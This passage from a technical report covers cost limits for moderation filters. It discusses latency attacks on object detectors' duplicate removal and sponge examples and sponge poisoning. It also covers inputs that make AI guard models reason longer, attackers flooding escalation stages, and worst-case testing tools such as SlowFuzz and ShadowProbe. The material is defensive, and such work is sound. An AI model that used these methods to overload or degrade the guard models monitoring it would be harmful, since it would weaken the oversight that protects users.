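NMS became 13.5 times slower, but the detector as a whole became only 2.5 times slower. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for the overall slowdown. If a stage normally takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *A* times slower, the total becomes 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long. Here *f* is 3/24.7, or about 0.12, so the total becomes 1 + 0.12 × 12.5 = 2.5 times as long.

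The slowdown was also far smaller than the comparison counts suggest. On still street scenes, the strongest pattern raised the average number of candidates from 80 to 19,200. In the worst case that means 58,000 times as many comparisons, yet NMS took only 17 times as long. Processors can make many comparisons at once, some boxes still overlap, and NMS has fixed costs that dominate when there are few candidates. The formula *k*(*k* − 1)/2 is therefore useful for setting limits but poor at predicting times. (Shapira and colleagues call the worst case "factorial", but it is quadratic.)

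The strongest pattern was also easy to notice, because the detector then found only 18% of the real objects. With a milder pattern, the detector still found 77% of them and produced 9,000 candidates on street scenes. On general photographs, which are closer to what users post, the milder pattern produced only 3,000 candidates, and NMS took 5.4 milliseconds instead of 2.2. A pattern made for one YOLO version had no effect on the other two, but patterns made using several versions worked on all the versions used to make them.

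In a later study, *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four published attacks, including Phantom Sponges, on 15 YOLO models. As Gu and colleagues report, the attacks didn't carry over to other YOLO versions or model sizes, and the reusable patterns failed on images from a different collection. When NMS ran on a graphics processor (GPU), the attacks could not produce enough candidates to exceed time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

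On an ordinary processor, the time taken by non-maximum suppression (NMS) depended on how many candidate boxes the model could produce. YOLOv5 produces up to 25,000, enough for NMS to take two seconds. YOLOv8 produces at most 8,000, which kept the time under 500 milliseconds. Monteuuis and colleagues measured these times on artificial sets of boxes rather than running every attack on every machine.

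Both studies tested general object detectors rather than moderation systems, and their time budgets came from uses such as driving. Gu and colleagues mention another attack that produced false objects on Google's commercial image-analysis service, but nobody reported whether the service slowed down. Moderation services are easier to attack in one respect, because an attacker can upload the exact pixels they want, with no camera in between. But the attacker would probably need to know which detector the service runs. For most teams, oversized archives and images are more urgent, because they work against any software that unpacks them without limits.

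### Ways to limit duplicate removal

The table compares the main repairs for 20,000 candidates that don't overlap.

| Repair | Comparisons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 million | – |
| Cap of 1,000 candidates before NMS | 499,500 | Can drop real objects |
| Cap of 300 boxes after NMS | 200 million | Saves no time in NMS |
| Stop NMS after keeping 300 boxes | Under 6 million | Can drop real objects |
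| Separate NMS for each of 10 equal classes | 20 million | All candidates may be in one class |
| Parallel NMS on a GPU | Up to 200 million, many at once | Memory; sharing with other work |
| Detector without NMS | None | Later stages can still slow down |

A team has to check whether its cap applies before or after NMS. Ultralytics, a widely used YOLO package, has a setting called `max_nms` that limits the candidates entering NMS (30,000 by default) and another, `max_det`, that limits the boxes coming out (300 by default). Monteuuis and colleagues lowered `max_det` to 10, and the number of boxes under attack fell from 152–300 to 6–8. Gu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that NMS took less time, because the cap took effect after NMS had finished. The default `max_nms` doesn't help either, because 30,000 is more candidates than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can produce, so a team that wants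 to protect NMS has to set it much lower. Gu and colleagues found no published measurements of how much time this saves under attack, so a team would have to measure it. *Overload* (2023), which presents another of the four attacks, recommends setting the limit separately for each type of hardware.

Grouping by class means comparing faces only with faces and weapons only with weapons. With ten classes of 2,000 candidates each, this reduces the comparisons to about a tenth. It works well on ordinary images, but Shapira and colleagues removed the benefit by making all the false objects the same class. Grouping also doesn't help a detector that looks only for faces, because it has only one class.

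Parallel suppression shortens the wait without reducing the worst-case number of comparisons. It can also use a lot of memory. With 20,000 boxes, storing the overlap of every box with every other takes 20,000 × 20,000 × 4 bytes = 1.6 GB for one image, and several workers may share the same GPU. The team should confirm that NMS runs on the GPU in production, because it can run on the CPU even when the network runs on the GPU.

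Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 and RT-DETR propose one box per object and need no NMS. *TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack on systems that pass these boxes to a tracker, which follows objects from one video frame to the next. Gu and colleagues report that the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal, but the tracker had to match many more boxes. The whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long with small changes to the images and one common tracker, and up to 13.5 times as long in a stress test with larger changes and a different tracker. A filter that tracks faces through a video to keep them blurred therefore needs a cap on the tracker too. For still images, removing NMS avoids the problem completely.

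Many services already re-encode uploaded images as JPEGs, which may provide unintended protection. When Monteuuis and colleagues tested JPEG compression, it returned one model's box count to normal for three of the four attacks. It was less reliable on other models, and they did not test images designed to survive compression.

### What a cap can miss

Shapira and colleagues object that a cap on candidates can help the attacker by making the detector miss real objects. A crowded photograph can cause the same problem without an attacker. If it shows 1,000 faces and the detector returns at most 300 boxes, at least 700 faces remain unblurred. A cap before NMS can take effect with fewer faces, because each face may have several candidates. At ten candidates per face, about 100 faces fill a cap of 1,000. Programs usually keep the highest-scoring candidates, so duplicates of large, clear faces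 displace the only candidates for small or partly hidden ones. False objects with high scores could displace a real weapon in the same way.

In *TrackFlood*, a cap that restored one system to almost normal speed under attack let through only 42% of the detections on clean images. A team should therefore choose its cap using the most crowded genuine images it expects, and measure both how long the filter takes and how many real objects it misses.

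The filter should also report when an image reaches the cap, so that the service doesn't treat an incomplete search as complete. A face-blurring service could then blur the whole image, or split it into overlapping tiles and run the detector on each with a separate cap. Four tiles take about four times as much network computation if each is processed at the original input size, so the number of tiles also needs a limit.

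## Bounding the cost of guard models

A guard model built on a language model first processes a text and then generates a verdict. The computation needed to process the text depends on its length, just as an object detector's network does the same work for every image of a given size, so a limit on input length bounds this step. Generating the verdict takes another step for each token, and the number of tokens can depend on the text's content, so the same limit doesn't bound the computation for the verdict.

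### The cost of reading

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of *d* numbers, and *d* is called the layer's width. A standard layer has about 12*d*² weights, which are numbers set during training. Applying a weight to a token takes one multiplication and one addition, so applying the layer's weights to *n* tokens takes about 2 × 12*d*² × *n* = 24*nd*² operations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule of two operations per weight to estimate that a model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations per token.

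The layer also compares the tokens with one another, a step called attention. There are *n*² pairs of tokens. Each comparison takes about 2*d* operations, and using the result takes another 2*d*, which adds 4*n*²*d* in total. This quadratic term equals the linear one when

4*n*²*d* = 24*nd*², or *n* = 6*d*.

For a width of 4,096, that is 24,576 tokens.

| Tokens | 24*nd*² (trillions) | 4*n*²*d* (trillions) | Total, compared with 1,000 tokens |
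|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 8,000 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10 times |
| 24,576 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 47 times |
| 100,000 | 40 | 164 | 487 times |

At 8,000 tokens, attention adds only about a third to the computation that grows linearly with input length, so a service with that limit can treat reading as roughly linear, but one that accepts 100,000 tokens can't. Many models compare each token only with earlier ones, and software that skips the unused half of the comparisons raises the length at which attention equals the linear computation to 12*d*, or 49,152 tokens. Other designs change this length too, so a team should time its own model at the longest input it accepts. Tokenizing the text takes separate computation and has its own worst case.

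### The cost of writing

A language model can store its intermediate results for earlier text, so writing a new token takes little more arithmetic than reading one. But the model reads many tokens in parallel, whereas it has to write them one at a time because each token depends on the ones before it.

For each token a guard model writes, the processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 16 GB, so a GPU that reads 2 TB per second needs 8 milliseconds to fetch them. At that speed, a one-token verdict takes 8 milliseconds, 100 tokens of reasoning take 0.8 seconds and 10,000 tokens take 80 seconds, even if the text under review is the same length in all three cases.

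### Three designs in current use

The guards that need the least computation read the text once and output a score for each category, without writing anything. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, which has 395 million weights and reads at most 512 tokens. It needs about a hundredth of the computation of a guard that writes out its reasoning. A linear probe needs even less, because it applies a simple formula to numbers that the protected model has already computed while handling the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, some 21,000 times fewer than the small separate model in their example.

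Other guards give a short verdict, such as "allow" or "block". Uber checks requests to its customer-facing agents this way, and checks the answers again before customers see them. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, report a median of 95 milliseconds per check, against a requirement of under 100. Uber's model has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and it was faster than a model with 8 billion weights, which took 170 milliseconds. Speed was not free. A slower candidate, at 150 milliseconds, let through 7% of the attacks in one test, while the chosen model let through 15%. (The chosen model also blocked slightly fewer legitimate requests.)

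The most flexible guards reason in writing before they decide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a written policy along with the content, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. OpenAI acknowledges that these models can be slow and require a lot of computation. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of all the computing power.

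*RealGuard* (2026) compares a guard that writes out its reasoning with one that replaces the written text with far fewer internal steps. With 8 billion weights, the guard that writes took 792 milliseconds and the other took 57. The faster guard was also slightly more accurate on user requests. In a related design from *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), the operator fixes the number of internal steps in advance, so the amount of computation this reasoning takes no longer depends on the content. The drawback is that a reviewer has no written reasoning to read.

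| Design | What the cost depends on | What to limit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed output | Input length | Input tokens |
| Short verdict | Input length, plus a few tokens | Input tokens; a very low output cap |
| Written reasoning first | Input length and content | Input tokens, output tokens and total time |

The last row carries the risk, so a team needs to know what it gets in return.

### What reasoning adds to accuracy

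Reasoning seems to add very little on standard moderation tests. Na trained the same language model on the same 127,465 examples in two ways, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. Na compared the two versions by F1 score, which is high (up to 100) only if a guard finds most harmful items and flags few harmless ones. The model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. A published reasoning guard with the same base model and more elaborate training scored 82.05, only 0.63 points above the version without reasoning. When Na made a reasoning guard write its argument again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. Na also warns that the tests may be too easy for reasoning to help.

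Results are more mixed when images are involved. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a guard that reads the text and image once with a somewhat larger guard that writes out its reasoning. The single-pass guard was about 150 times faster and scored slightly higher on model responses (77.31 against 76.56). The reasoning guard scored higher on user prompts (78.71 against 75.91), mostly because of tests that consisted only of images.

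Reasoning helps much more with rules the model did not learn in training. Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) tests models on new rules added by an online shop, such as a rule against goods that infringe intellectual property. Reasoning raised the F1 score of a general-purpose model, Qwen3-8B, from 49 to 92. But Alibaba's own guard, trained to follow new rules, scored 91 without reasoning first. A team that can train its own guard may therefore get much of the benefit with a fixed amount of computation.

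*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning generally improved overall accuracy, but on most datasets it made the models catch fewer harmful items when the operator allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless ones. Large services often need a limit at least that strict, since 1% of a million harmless posts is 10,000 wrongly flagged posts.

OpenAI recommends its reasoning guards for new or subtle harms, for teams with few labelled examples, and for cases where speed matters less than a good explanation, but says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, on an internal test that applied several policies to each text, the larger model got every policy right for only 46.3% of texts. I expect a fixed-output classifier to be the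 better default for most teams with a stable policy and plenty of examples.

### Sponge examples

Attacks on the running time of neural networks are older than guard models. In 2020 Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", inputs that make a model use far more time or energy than other inputs of the same size. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that they increased energy use and latency about 30-fold on language models whose internals they could inspect. With a single input, they also raised the response time of a commercial translation service, which they could only query, from about a millisecond to several seconds.

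Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and a sponge example leaves them fewer zeros to skip. This matters little for a fixed-output guard on an ordinary GPU, which usually carries out those multiplications anyway. A sponge example can also make a language model process or write more tokens, which matters for any guard that writes at length.

Later research introduced new forms of the first kind of attack and ways to run it with less computation. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) showed that someone who controls a few updates during training can make a model use more energy and time on every input, almost cancelling the savings from specialised chips. A team that downloads a guard model should therefore measure its energy use and processing time as well as its accuracy. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity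 and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes simpler attacks on image models that worked about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

Zhou and colleagues reported in June 2026 that inputs can make the guard models that protect AI agents reason many times longer, and that the mitigations they tested did not fully solve the problem.

### Output caps and early verdicts

The basic protection is for the serving software to cap the number of tokens the guard may write. A team can calculate the cap from the time available. At 8 milliseconds per token, a guard with one second for writing can produce 125 tokens. The cap has to include any reasoning that the model's interface hides from the caller.

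Instructing a guard model to reason briefly can reduce its latency but doesn't cap it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites measurements by Sreedhar and colleagues, in which unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to a guard's latency and reasoning limited to one sentence added 34.9%. A check that takes 100 milliseconds without reasoning would thus take about 271 or 135 milliseconds, respectively. These measurements used ordinary test inputs, and the instruction doesn't prevent the model from writing more on an unusual one.

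A cap limits the guard's computation but can cut it off before it reaches a verdict, and the service then has to fail open or fail closed. This happens less often if the guard gives its verdict first. YuFeng-XGuard gives its risk category in the first token, and the probability of that token serves as a confidence score. The guard then writes an explanation only if the operator wants one. *Protect* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which the service acts as soon as the label is complete and logs the explanation when it arrives.

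Giving the verdict first loses the gain on unfamiliar rules, because reasoning that follows a verdict can't improve it. A compromise is to take a quick verdict on everything, then let the guard reason, up to a cap, only when its confidence is low. If the guard reaches the cap, the quick verdict stands. Explanations need their own cap, because they occupy the same GPUs even when no user is waiting for them.

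### A cheap first stage and a fixed-cost fallback

Running a small guard on everything and a larger one only on doubtful cases saves a great deal of computation on ordinary traffic. Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, runs a probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. It needs 3.5% as much computation as the company's previous system. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a similar saving in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They combined a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a lower error rate than with Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

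Such savings depend on the share of traffic that reaches the second stage, which an attacker can try to raise. In the table, 1 is the compute needed to run the second stage on every exchange. The first row is an earlier Anthropic system, whose first stage used about a third as much compute as its second.

| First stage | Usual share escalated | Usual cost | Cost if everything is escalated | Increase |
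|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model | 10% | 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 | 1.33 | 3 times |
| Probe | 5.5% | About 0.055 | About 1 | 18 times |

The probe system uses less compute in both cases, but the load on its second stage rises much more in the worst case. An operator who buys only enough GPUs for the usual 5.5% will have about an eighteenth of what the worst case needs.

A badly chosen threshold can cause the same problem without an attacker. In one test in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), the second stage classified texts scoring above 0.15 as harmful, but passed any text scoring within 0.15 of that threshold to the next stage. Most of the texts fell in this range, from 0 to 0.30. Average latency was 74.5 milliseconds, compared with 58.6 when the margin was 0.05.

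Published costs may also leave out the part that varies. Kramár and colleagues counted Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning tokens as free, and note that the model often wrote many more than the 128-token minimum they set.

The first stage can also serve as the fallback. If a classifier such as LeanGuard has already scored every text, its score is available when the reasoning guard reaches its cap or has no capacity for another check. The operator can apply a stricter threshold in those cases. LeanGuard has a 512-token limit, so longer texts need splitting, and each additional piece takes more compute.

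### Caching and separate capacity

A guard model that applies a written policy would normally process the policy again for every post. If the policy comes first in the prompt, the server can store its intermediate results and reuse them. With a policy of 2,000 tokens and a post of 200, the guard then processes 200 new tokens instead of 2,200. Placing the post or a timestamp before the policy prevents this reuse, because everything after a changed token must be processed again. Storing verdicts for identical posts saves work on viral content but doesn't stop an attacker, who can change one character each time. Capacity plans should therefore assume that the user's text is never cached.

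Caching matters even more for guards that check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Na's single-pass guard rereads the whole answer so far after every sentence. For a 1,000-token answer made of 40 sentences of 25 tokens, it reads 25 + 50 + … + 1,000 = 20,500 tokens. The number of tokens read grows quadratically with the length of the answer, even before counting the computation for attention. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of the rereading by caching the earlier text. This works for models that read from left to right, but not for encoders such as LeanGuard, in which later words change the representation of earlier ones.

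The reasoning guard should have its own GPUs, or at least a fixed share of a common pool, so that long checks can't take capacity from the first stage or the main model. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning guard in the background and intervenes if the guard finds something unsafe. Users don't wait for the verdict, but they may see harmful content before the check finishes. The background work also still needs a limit.

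### Planning for the longest verdicts

Suppose a service checks 50 posts a second with a reasoning guard that generates 100 tokens per post on average and at most 1,000. Each GPU runs 20 checks at once and takes 8 milliseconds per token for each check, so it generates 20 / 0.008 = 2,500 tokens per second.

| Plan | Tokens written per second | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | 2 |
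| Every check reaches the cap | 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 | 20 |
| Every check reaches a cap of 250 | 50 × 250 = 12,500 | 5 |
| Cheap first stage; at most 5 reasoning checks per second | 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 | 2 |

With two GPUs and no first stage, five posts a second that reach the cap use all the capacity of a service meant to handle 50. The last plan also has two GPUs, but it can't run out of capacity this way because it limits both the number of reasoning checks and the length of each. If the first stage escalates 5.5% of ordinary posts, 2.75 a second get a reasoning check, which is below the limit of five.

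During an attack, only the first stage checks posts above that limit. An attacker can still make the filter less accurate by filling the five places, but can't stop the other checks. A 1,000-token check takes eight seconds however many GPUs the service has, so a service that needs faster answers must lower the cap.

The plan needs a similar calculation for reading posts. If posts average 500 tokens and the limit is 8,000, a post at the limit has 16 times as many tokens as the average one. With a layer width of 4,096, it takes about 21 times as much computation, because attention computation grows with the square of the post's length.

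## Finding worst-case inputs before release

Each stage of a filter needs its own worst-case test, because an input that stalls the tokenizer may pass through the pattern rules quickly. Testing starts with a list of what each stage receives, how large that input can be, and how the running time should grow with input size. The table shows such a list for an imaginary service that accepts posts of up to 10,000 characters.

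| Stage | Largest input | Expected growth | First input to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpacking attachments | 50 MB unpacked | Linear | A very compressible file |
| Normalizing | 10,000 characters | Linear | One letter with many combining marks |
| Parsing markup | 20,000 characters | Linear | Unclosed tags |
| Pattern rules | 20,000 characters | Linear | Long near misses |
| Tokenizing | 20,000 characters | Slightly above linear | A long row of dashes |
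| Guard model | 8,000 tokens in, 250 out | Slightly above linear | A post that fills both limits |

The second column gives the largest input a stage can receive from the previous one, which may be larger than what the user sent. In this example, normalizing can lengthen a post, so the service applies a second limit of 20,000 characters after that step. If nobody can fill in a cell, the team has found a problem before running any test.

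### Doubling the input

A growth test measures the same stage on inputs of increasing size. If the running time is *T* = *C* × *n*<sup>*k*</sup> for an input of size *n*, doubling *n* multiplies *T* by 2<sup>*k*</sup>. The exponent is therefore

*k* = log₂(time for 2*n* / time for *n*).

A ratio of two gives an exponent of 1, which means linear growth, and a ratio of four gives 2, which means quadratic growth.

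Timing noise can make it hard to tell a linear check from a quadratic one. If each measurement may be up to 20% too high or too low, doubling the input could give a time ratio as high as 2 × 1.2/0.8 = 3 for a linear check and as low as 4 × 0.8/1.2 = 2.67 for a quadratic one. A tester who sees a ratio of 2.8 can't tell which kind of check produced it. The tester can reduce the effect of these errors on the estimated exponent by comparing sizes that are further apart and dividing the base-2 logarithm of the time ratio by the number of doublings.

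| Doublings | Exponent measured for a linear check | Exponent measured for a quadratic check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 to 1.58 | 1.42 to 2.58 |
| 2 | 0.71 to 1.29 | 1.71 to 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 1.88 to 2.12 |

The published timings for rows of dashes illustrate this on real code. When the input doubled three times, from 4,096 to 32,768 dashes, the harmony library's time rose from 0.032 to 2.224 seconds, a factor of 69.5, so the exponent is log₂(69.5)/3 = 2.04. The time for Hugging Face's tokenizer rose by a factor of 10.8, which gives an exponent of 1.14. Growth of *n* log *n* would give about 1.11 over this range, so the tokenizer's result is no cause for concern. A team could investigate any exponent above 1.5.

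A fixed start-up time makes every check appear to scale better than linearly on small inputs, so testers should leave out sizes at which the check takes hardly longer than it does on an empty input. If a check takes exponential time, going from 20 to 40 characters could multiply that time by a million. To test for this, the tester instead starts with about ten characters, adds one repeated unit at a time, and looks for a time that grows by a constant factor with each addition. The test should run in a separate process that the tester can kill.

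In *ShadowProbe*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate growth tests as part of a tool that searches code for slow functions. The tool first finds the smallest and largest input sizes that give usable running times, then tests sizes between them, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Between 100 and 10,000, for example, it tries √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 next. It does three runs at each size.

Fitting a curve to measured times can still give the wrong answer. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark of code written by language models, estimates growth this way, and on hard problems its estimates of running time were right in 84% of the cases checked. A growth test also covers only the inputs that someone tried. Stack Overflow's trimming regex, for example, would have looked linear on any text without long runs of blanks.

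### Counting steps

Counting the instructions, loop passes or regex steps a program executes gives more consistent results than timing it. Most filter code executes the same instructions every time it gets the same input, but its measured time also includes interruptions by other programs.

Petsios and colleagues compared instruction counts and clock time as guides for automatically finding slow inputs. Their tool, SlowFuzz, searched for lists that would slow down OpenBSD's version of quicksort, a common sorting method. It found a list that took 3.3 times as many instructions as the fastest one when guided by instruction counts, but never exceeded a 23% slowdown when guided by clock time. The clock version kept an input only if it was slower than every earlier one, so a single interrupted run could record a misleadingly long time and cause the tool to discard inputs that were actually slower.

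Step counts are suited to finding slow inputs and estimating how the work grows with input size. They leave out time spent waiting for memory or a GPU, so the team still needs clock times on production hardware to calculate how many slow inputs would fill the filter's capacity.

### What static regex checkers look for

A static checker analyses a pattern without running it on any text. The more thorough checkers convert the pattern into an automaton, a set of states and the characters that move the engine between them, which linear-time engines also use. They then search the automaton for ambiguity. In an exponential pattern, the engine can leave a state and return to it by two different routes while reading the same characters. In `(b+)+c`, for example, the engine can read "bb" by staying in the inner repetition or by starting a new group, and both routes lead to the same state.

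To find polynomial patterns, the checker looks for two separate loops that accept the same characters, where the second can be reached from the first, as in `a*a*`.

Ambiguity is harmful only if the match can fail. A complete report therefore has three parts: a beginning that leads into the loop, a middle to repeat, and an ending that prevents a match. The tester can use these parts in a growth test by varying how many times the middle repeats.

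Simple checkers look only at how a pattern is written. If a checker flags every repetition inside another, it will reject `^\w+( \w+)* ?$`, which safely matches words separated by spaces. It will also miss `\s+$`, which has only one repetition but makes the engine restart at every blank. Checkers that analyse the pattern's automaton avoid many of these mistakes, but they have to approximate features that an automaton can't represent, such as backreferences. They raise false alarms if the approximation allows too many routes and miss problems if it allows too few. Even a correct analysis can be irrelevant if it assumes a backtracking engine and the service uses a linear-time one.

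Bhuiyan and colleagues group the tools in their review by method.

| Method | Examples | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about how patterns are written | safe-regex, regexploit | Fast enough for every code change | Accuracy varies greatly; safe-regex raises many false alarms |
| Automaton analysis | RXXR2, RAT | Considers all texts | Approximations; complex patterns take long to analyse |
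| Running trial texts | ReScue, SlowFuzz | Each finding is a measured slowdown | Slow, and misses inputs it doesn't try |
| Analysis, then a trial run | ReDoSHunter, Revealer, Rengar | Fewer false alarms | Usually tests the pattern without the surrounding program |

In one comparison cited in the review, ReScue took 2,055 times as long as RXXR2. The threshold for what counts as slow also varies. In some studies, a pattern counts as vulnerable if a text makes it take 100,000 steps, while in another the threshold is 10 billion. An engine that does 100 million steps a second would reach the first threshold in a millisecond and the second in 100 seconds. A team should base its own threshold on the time it can allow per post.

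*An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues, 2026) compares five checkers on the same collections of patterns, including 2,853 from a public library that developers often copy from. The tools disagreed substantially about which patterns were vulnerable, so a clean report from one checker is weak evidence that a pattern is safe. Using two checkers with different methods, then timing every string they produce on the production engine, would give better evidence.

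RegexScalpel repairs slow patterns automatically, often by limiting how many times part of a pattern can repeat. This changes what the pattern matches. Comparing the original and repaired patterns only on short strings would not reveal a limit of, say, 50 repetitions, so the reviewer also has to test longer strings.

### Strings that survive the surrounding code

A string that stalls a pattern tested on its own may never reach that pattern in the real program. *PUFFERDOS* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a popular syntax-highlighting library. An earlier type of tool produced a 500,000-character string that stalled one of the library's patterns for about ten seconds. But the library cuts its input to 1,000 characters before using that pattern, so the string did not show that the library was vulnerable.

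PufferDoS looks for much shorter strings and then follows the program's code to check that they arrive intact. Its strings were on average 97 to 3,872 times shorter than Rengar's, depending on the slowdown required of both tools. It reproduced 96.8% of 31 known vulnerabilities, compared with 77.4% for Rengar. It also found 59 new ones in 12 open-source projects, including one in the highlighting library, and developers had confirmed 21 of them by the time of writing. A length limit that blocks one tool's string may therefore still let through a shorter one that works.

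### Fuzzing for slowness

Regex checkers can't test an archive reader or a hash table. SlowFuzz can work on any program that it can run and instrument, because it needs no knowledge of the algorithm. It repeats a short loop:

1. Pick an input from the current collection.
2. Change it at random, for example by altering a byte or reordering a few.
3. Run the program and count the instructions executed.
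4. Keep the new input if it took more work than the earlier ones.

Petsios and colleagues illustrate this with a quicksort that is slowest on lists already in order. Sorting 8, 5, 3, 7, 9 executes 37 lines of code. Changing the 8 to a 1 brings the list closer to sorted order and raises the count to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list. Further changes eventually produce a fully sorted list, although SlowFuzz does not check for order. It also tracks which kinds of change, at which positions, have raised the count before, and tries those more often.

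| Program tested | Slowest input found |
|---|---|
| Insertion sort, 64 bytes | 41.6 times the fastest; 85% of the theoretical worst case |
| Simple quicksort, 64 bytes | 5.1 times the fastest; 84% of the theoretical worst case |
| Quicksort from GNU and NetBSD | 26% and 9% slower than the fastest |
| PHP hash table, 64 keys | 20 collisions out of a possible 64 |
| 25 patterns from web application firewalls | 8% to 25% slower than the fastest |
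| bzip2 decompression, files up to 250 bytes | About 300 times slower |

The bzip2 result shows SlowFuzz at its best. For the first hour, every file took about 0.0006 seconds to unpack, so a team that stopped then would have found nothing. SlowFuzz then changed a header byte that switched on an obsolete feature, and within six minutes it had a file that took 0.1 seconds. A later change to two bytes made the program call its main routine 4,845 times instead of once, which raised the time to about 0.2 seconds. A conventional fuzzer found nothing slower than 0.0008 seconds.

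The fuzzer did much worse on the hash table. In 40 hours, it went from an input with eight colliding keys to one with 20. Crosby and Wallach used the hash function itself to compute about 90,000 colliding keys in about an hour. Random changes are a poor way to satisfy an exact equation, so a team should read the code to check whether its hash function uses a secret.

The small slowdowns on firewall patterns are only the worst that the search found, so they don't show that those patterns are safe. In another experiment, SlowFuzz varied the pattern instead of the text, with patterns limited to ten characters. It produced 765 super-linear and 78 exponential patterns without any knowledge of regex structure, which suggests a risk for services that accept patterns from users.

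SlowFuzz also records only roughly how often the program takes each route between blocks of code, putting every count of 128 or more in the same range. An input that repeats a loop 20,000 times may therefore look no worse than one that repeats it 200 times. Petsios and colleagues suggest using more precise counters.

### Adding symbolic execution

Fuzzers have trouble reaching code that runs only under a very specific condition. If a parser takes a slow path only when a four-byte field has one particular value, a random value has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering it. Symbolic execution can find the value directly. It represents the input as symbols, records the conditions that lead to each branch, and gives them to a solver that calculates an input that satisfies them.

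*Badger* (Noller, Kersten and Păsăreanu, 2018) combines the two methods for Java programs. The fuzzer and the symbolic part run side by side and exchange the inputs that make the program do the most work. In an example with a three-number insertion sort, the first input causes 7 jumps between parts of the program. The symbolic part then picks an untried outcome of one comparison, which requires the first number to be no greater than the second and the second to be greater than the third. The solver returns 1, 1, 0, which raises the number of jumps to 10.

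On an insertion sort of 64 numbers, Badger took 61 minutes to find an input as slow as the one its fuzzer alone found in 219 minutes. The gain was greatest on an image processor, where certain pixel values made one loop run far longer. Badger built a valid two-by-two-pixel JPEG that took 40 times as much work to process as the starting image, the theoretical maximum for that size. It had no clear benefit on quicksort, and on a hash table its best run found 31 collisions, compared with 39 for the fuzzer alone.

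Badger can also maximise a quantity that the user defines. A filter team could choose bytes unpacked or boxes proposed, which may matter more than instructions executed. *PathFuzzing* (2025) applies a similar combination of fuzzing and symbolic execution to Python and reports some advantages over either method alone.

### Using language models to find slow code

ShadowProbe uses a language model to write the test. It first selects functions that contain nested loops or recursion, or that call potentially expensive library operations inside a loop. For example, the Python statement `s = s[1:]` removes the first character of a text by copying the rest. Repeating this in a loop until the text is empty copies about *n*²/2 characters for a text of length *n*, or five billion when *n* is 100,000. A reviewer may assume the code runs in linear time because it has only one loop.

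For each selected function, the tool gathers the code that the function depends on and asks the model for several generators, small programs that build a suspect input of any requested size. It runs them all, keeps the one whose inputs produce the steepest growth, and applies the growth test to it. Model fees are about $0.006 per function.

Xie and colleagues tested the tool on 281 functions from Python's email module, of which 69 had super-linear cost by their own manual review.

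| Method | Slow functions found (of 69) | False alarms (of 212) |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe | 49 | 27 |
| ShadowProbe with one generator per function | 37 | 25 |
| ShadowProbe without running the code | 5 | 7 |
| HypoFuzz, a fuzzer guided by running time | 5 | 0 |

The model missed 93% of the slow functions when it judged them without running any code. Stronger models may do better, but the result supports asking a model for an input generator and measuring the effect of the inputs, since the measurement also shows the team how bad the problem is. HypoFuzz raised no false alarms but needed considerable manual preparation.

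ShadowProbe found 162 previously unknown cases across five large projects. When the paper appeared, maintainers had confirmed 84 and fixed 41. Many of the cases were in the email module, which matters to mail filters, and several of that module's public functions share one quadratic parser. Three cases were in vLLM, which many operators use to run language models, and maintainers confirmed all three.

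AI-assisted audits can also find flaws when the code itself contains no slow pattern. Red Hat says an internal audit called Project Glasswing, which it associates with Anthropic's Mythos model, found the flaw in its guardrails detector. The dangerous pattern arrived with the request, so a regex checker that scanned the source code would not have found it. People still had to judge how serious the flaw was. Red Hat's record doesn't include the audit's total findings or false alarms, so this case provides little evidence about how reliable such audits are.

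### How serious is a slow regex?

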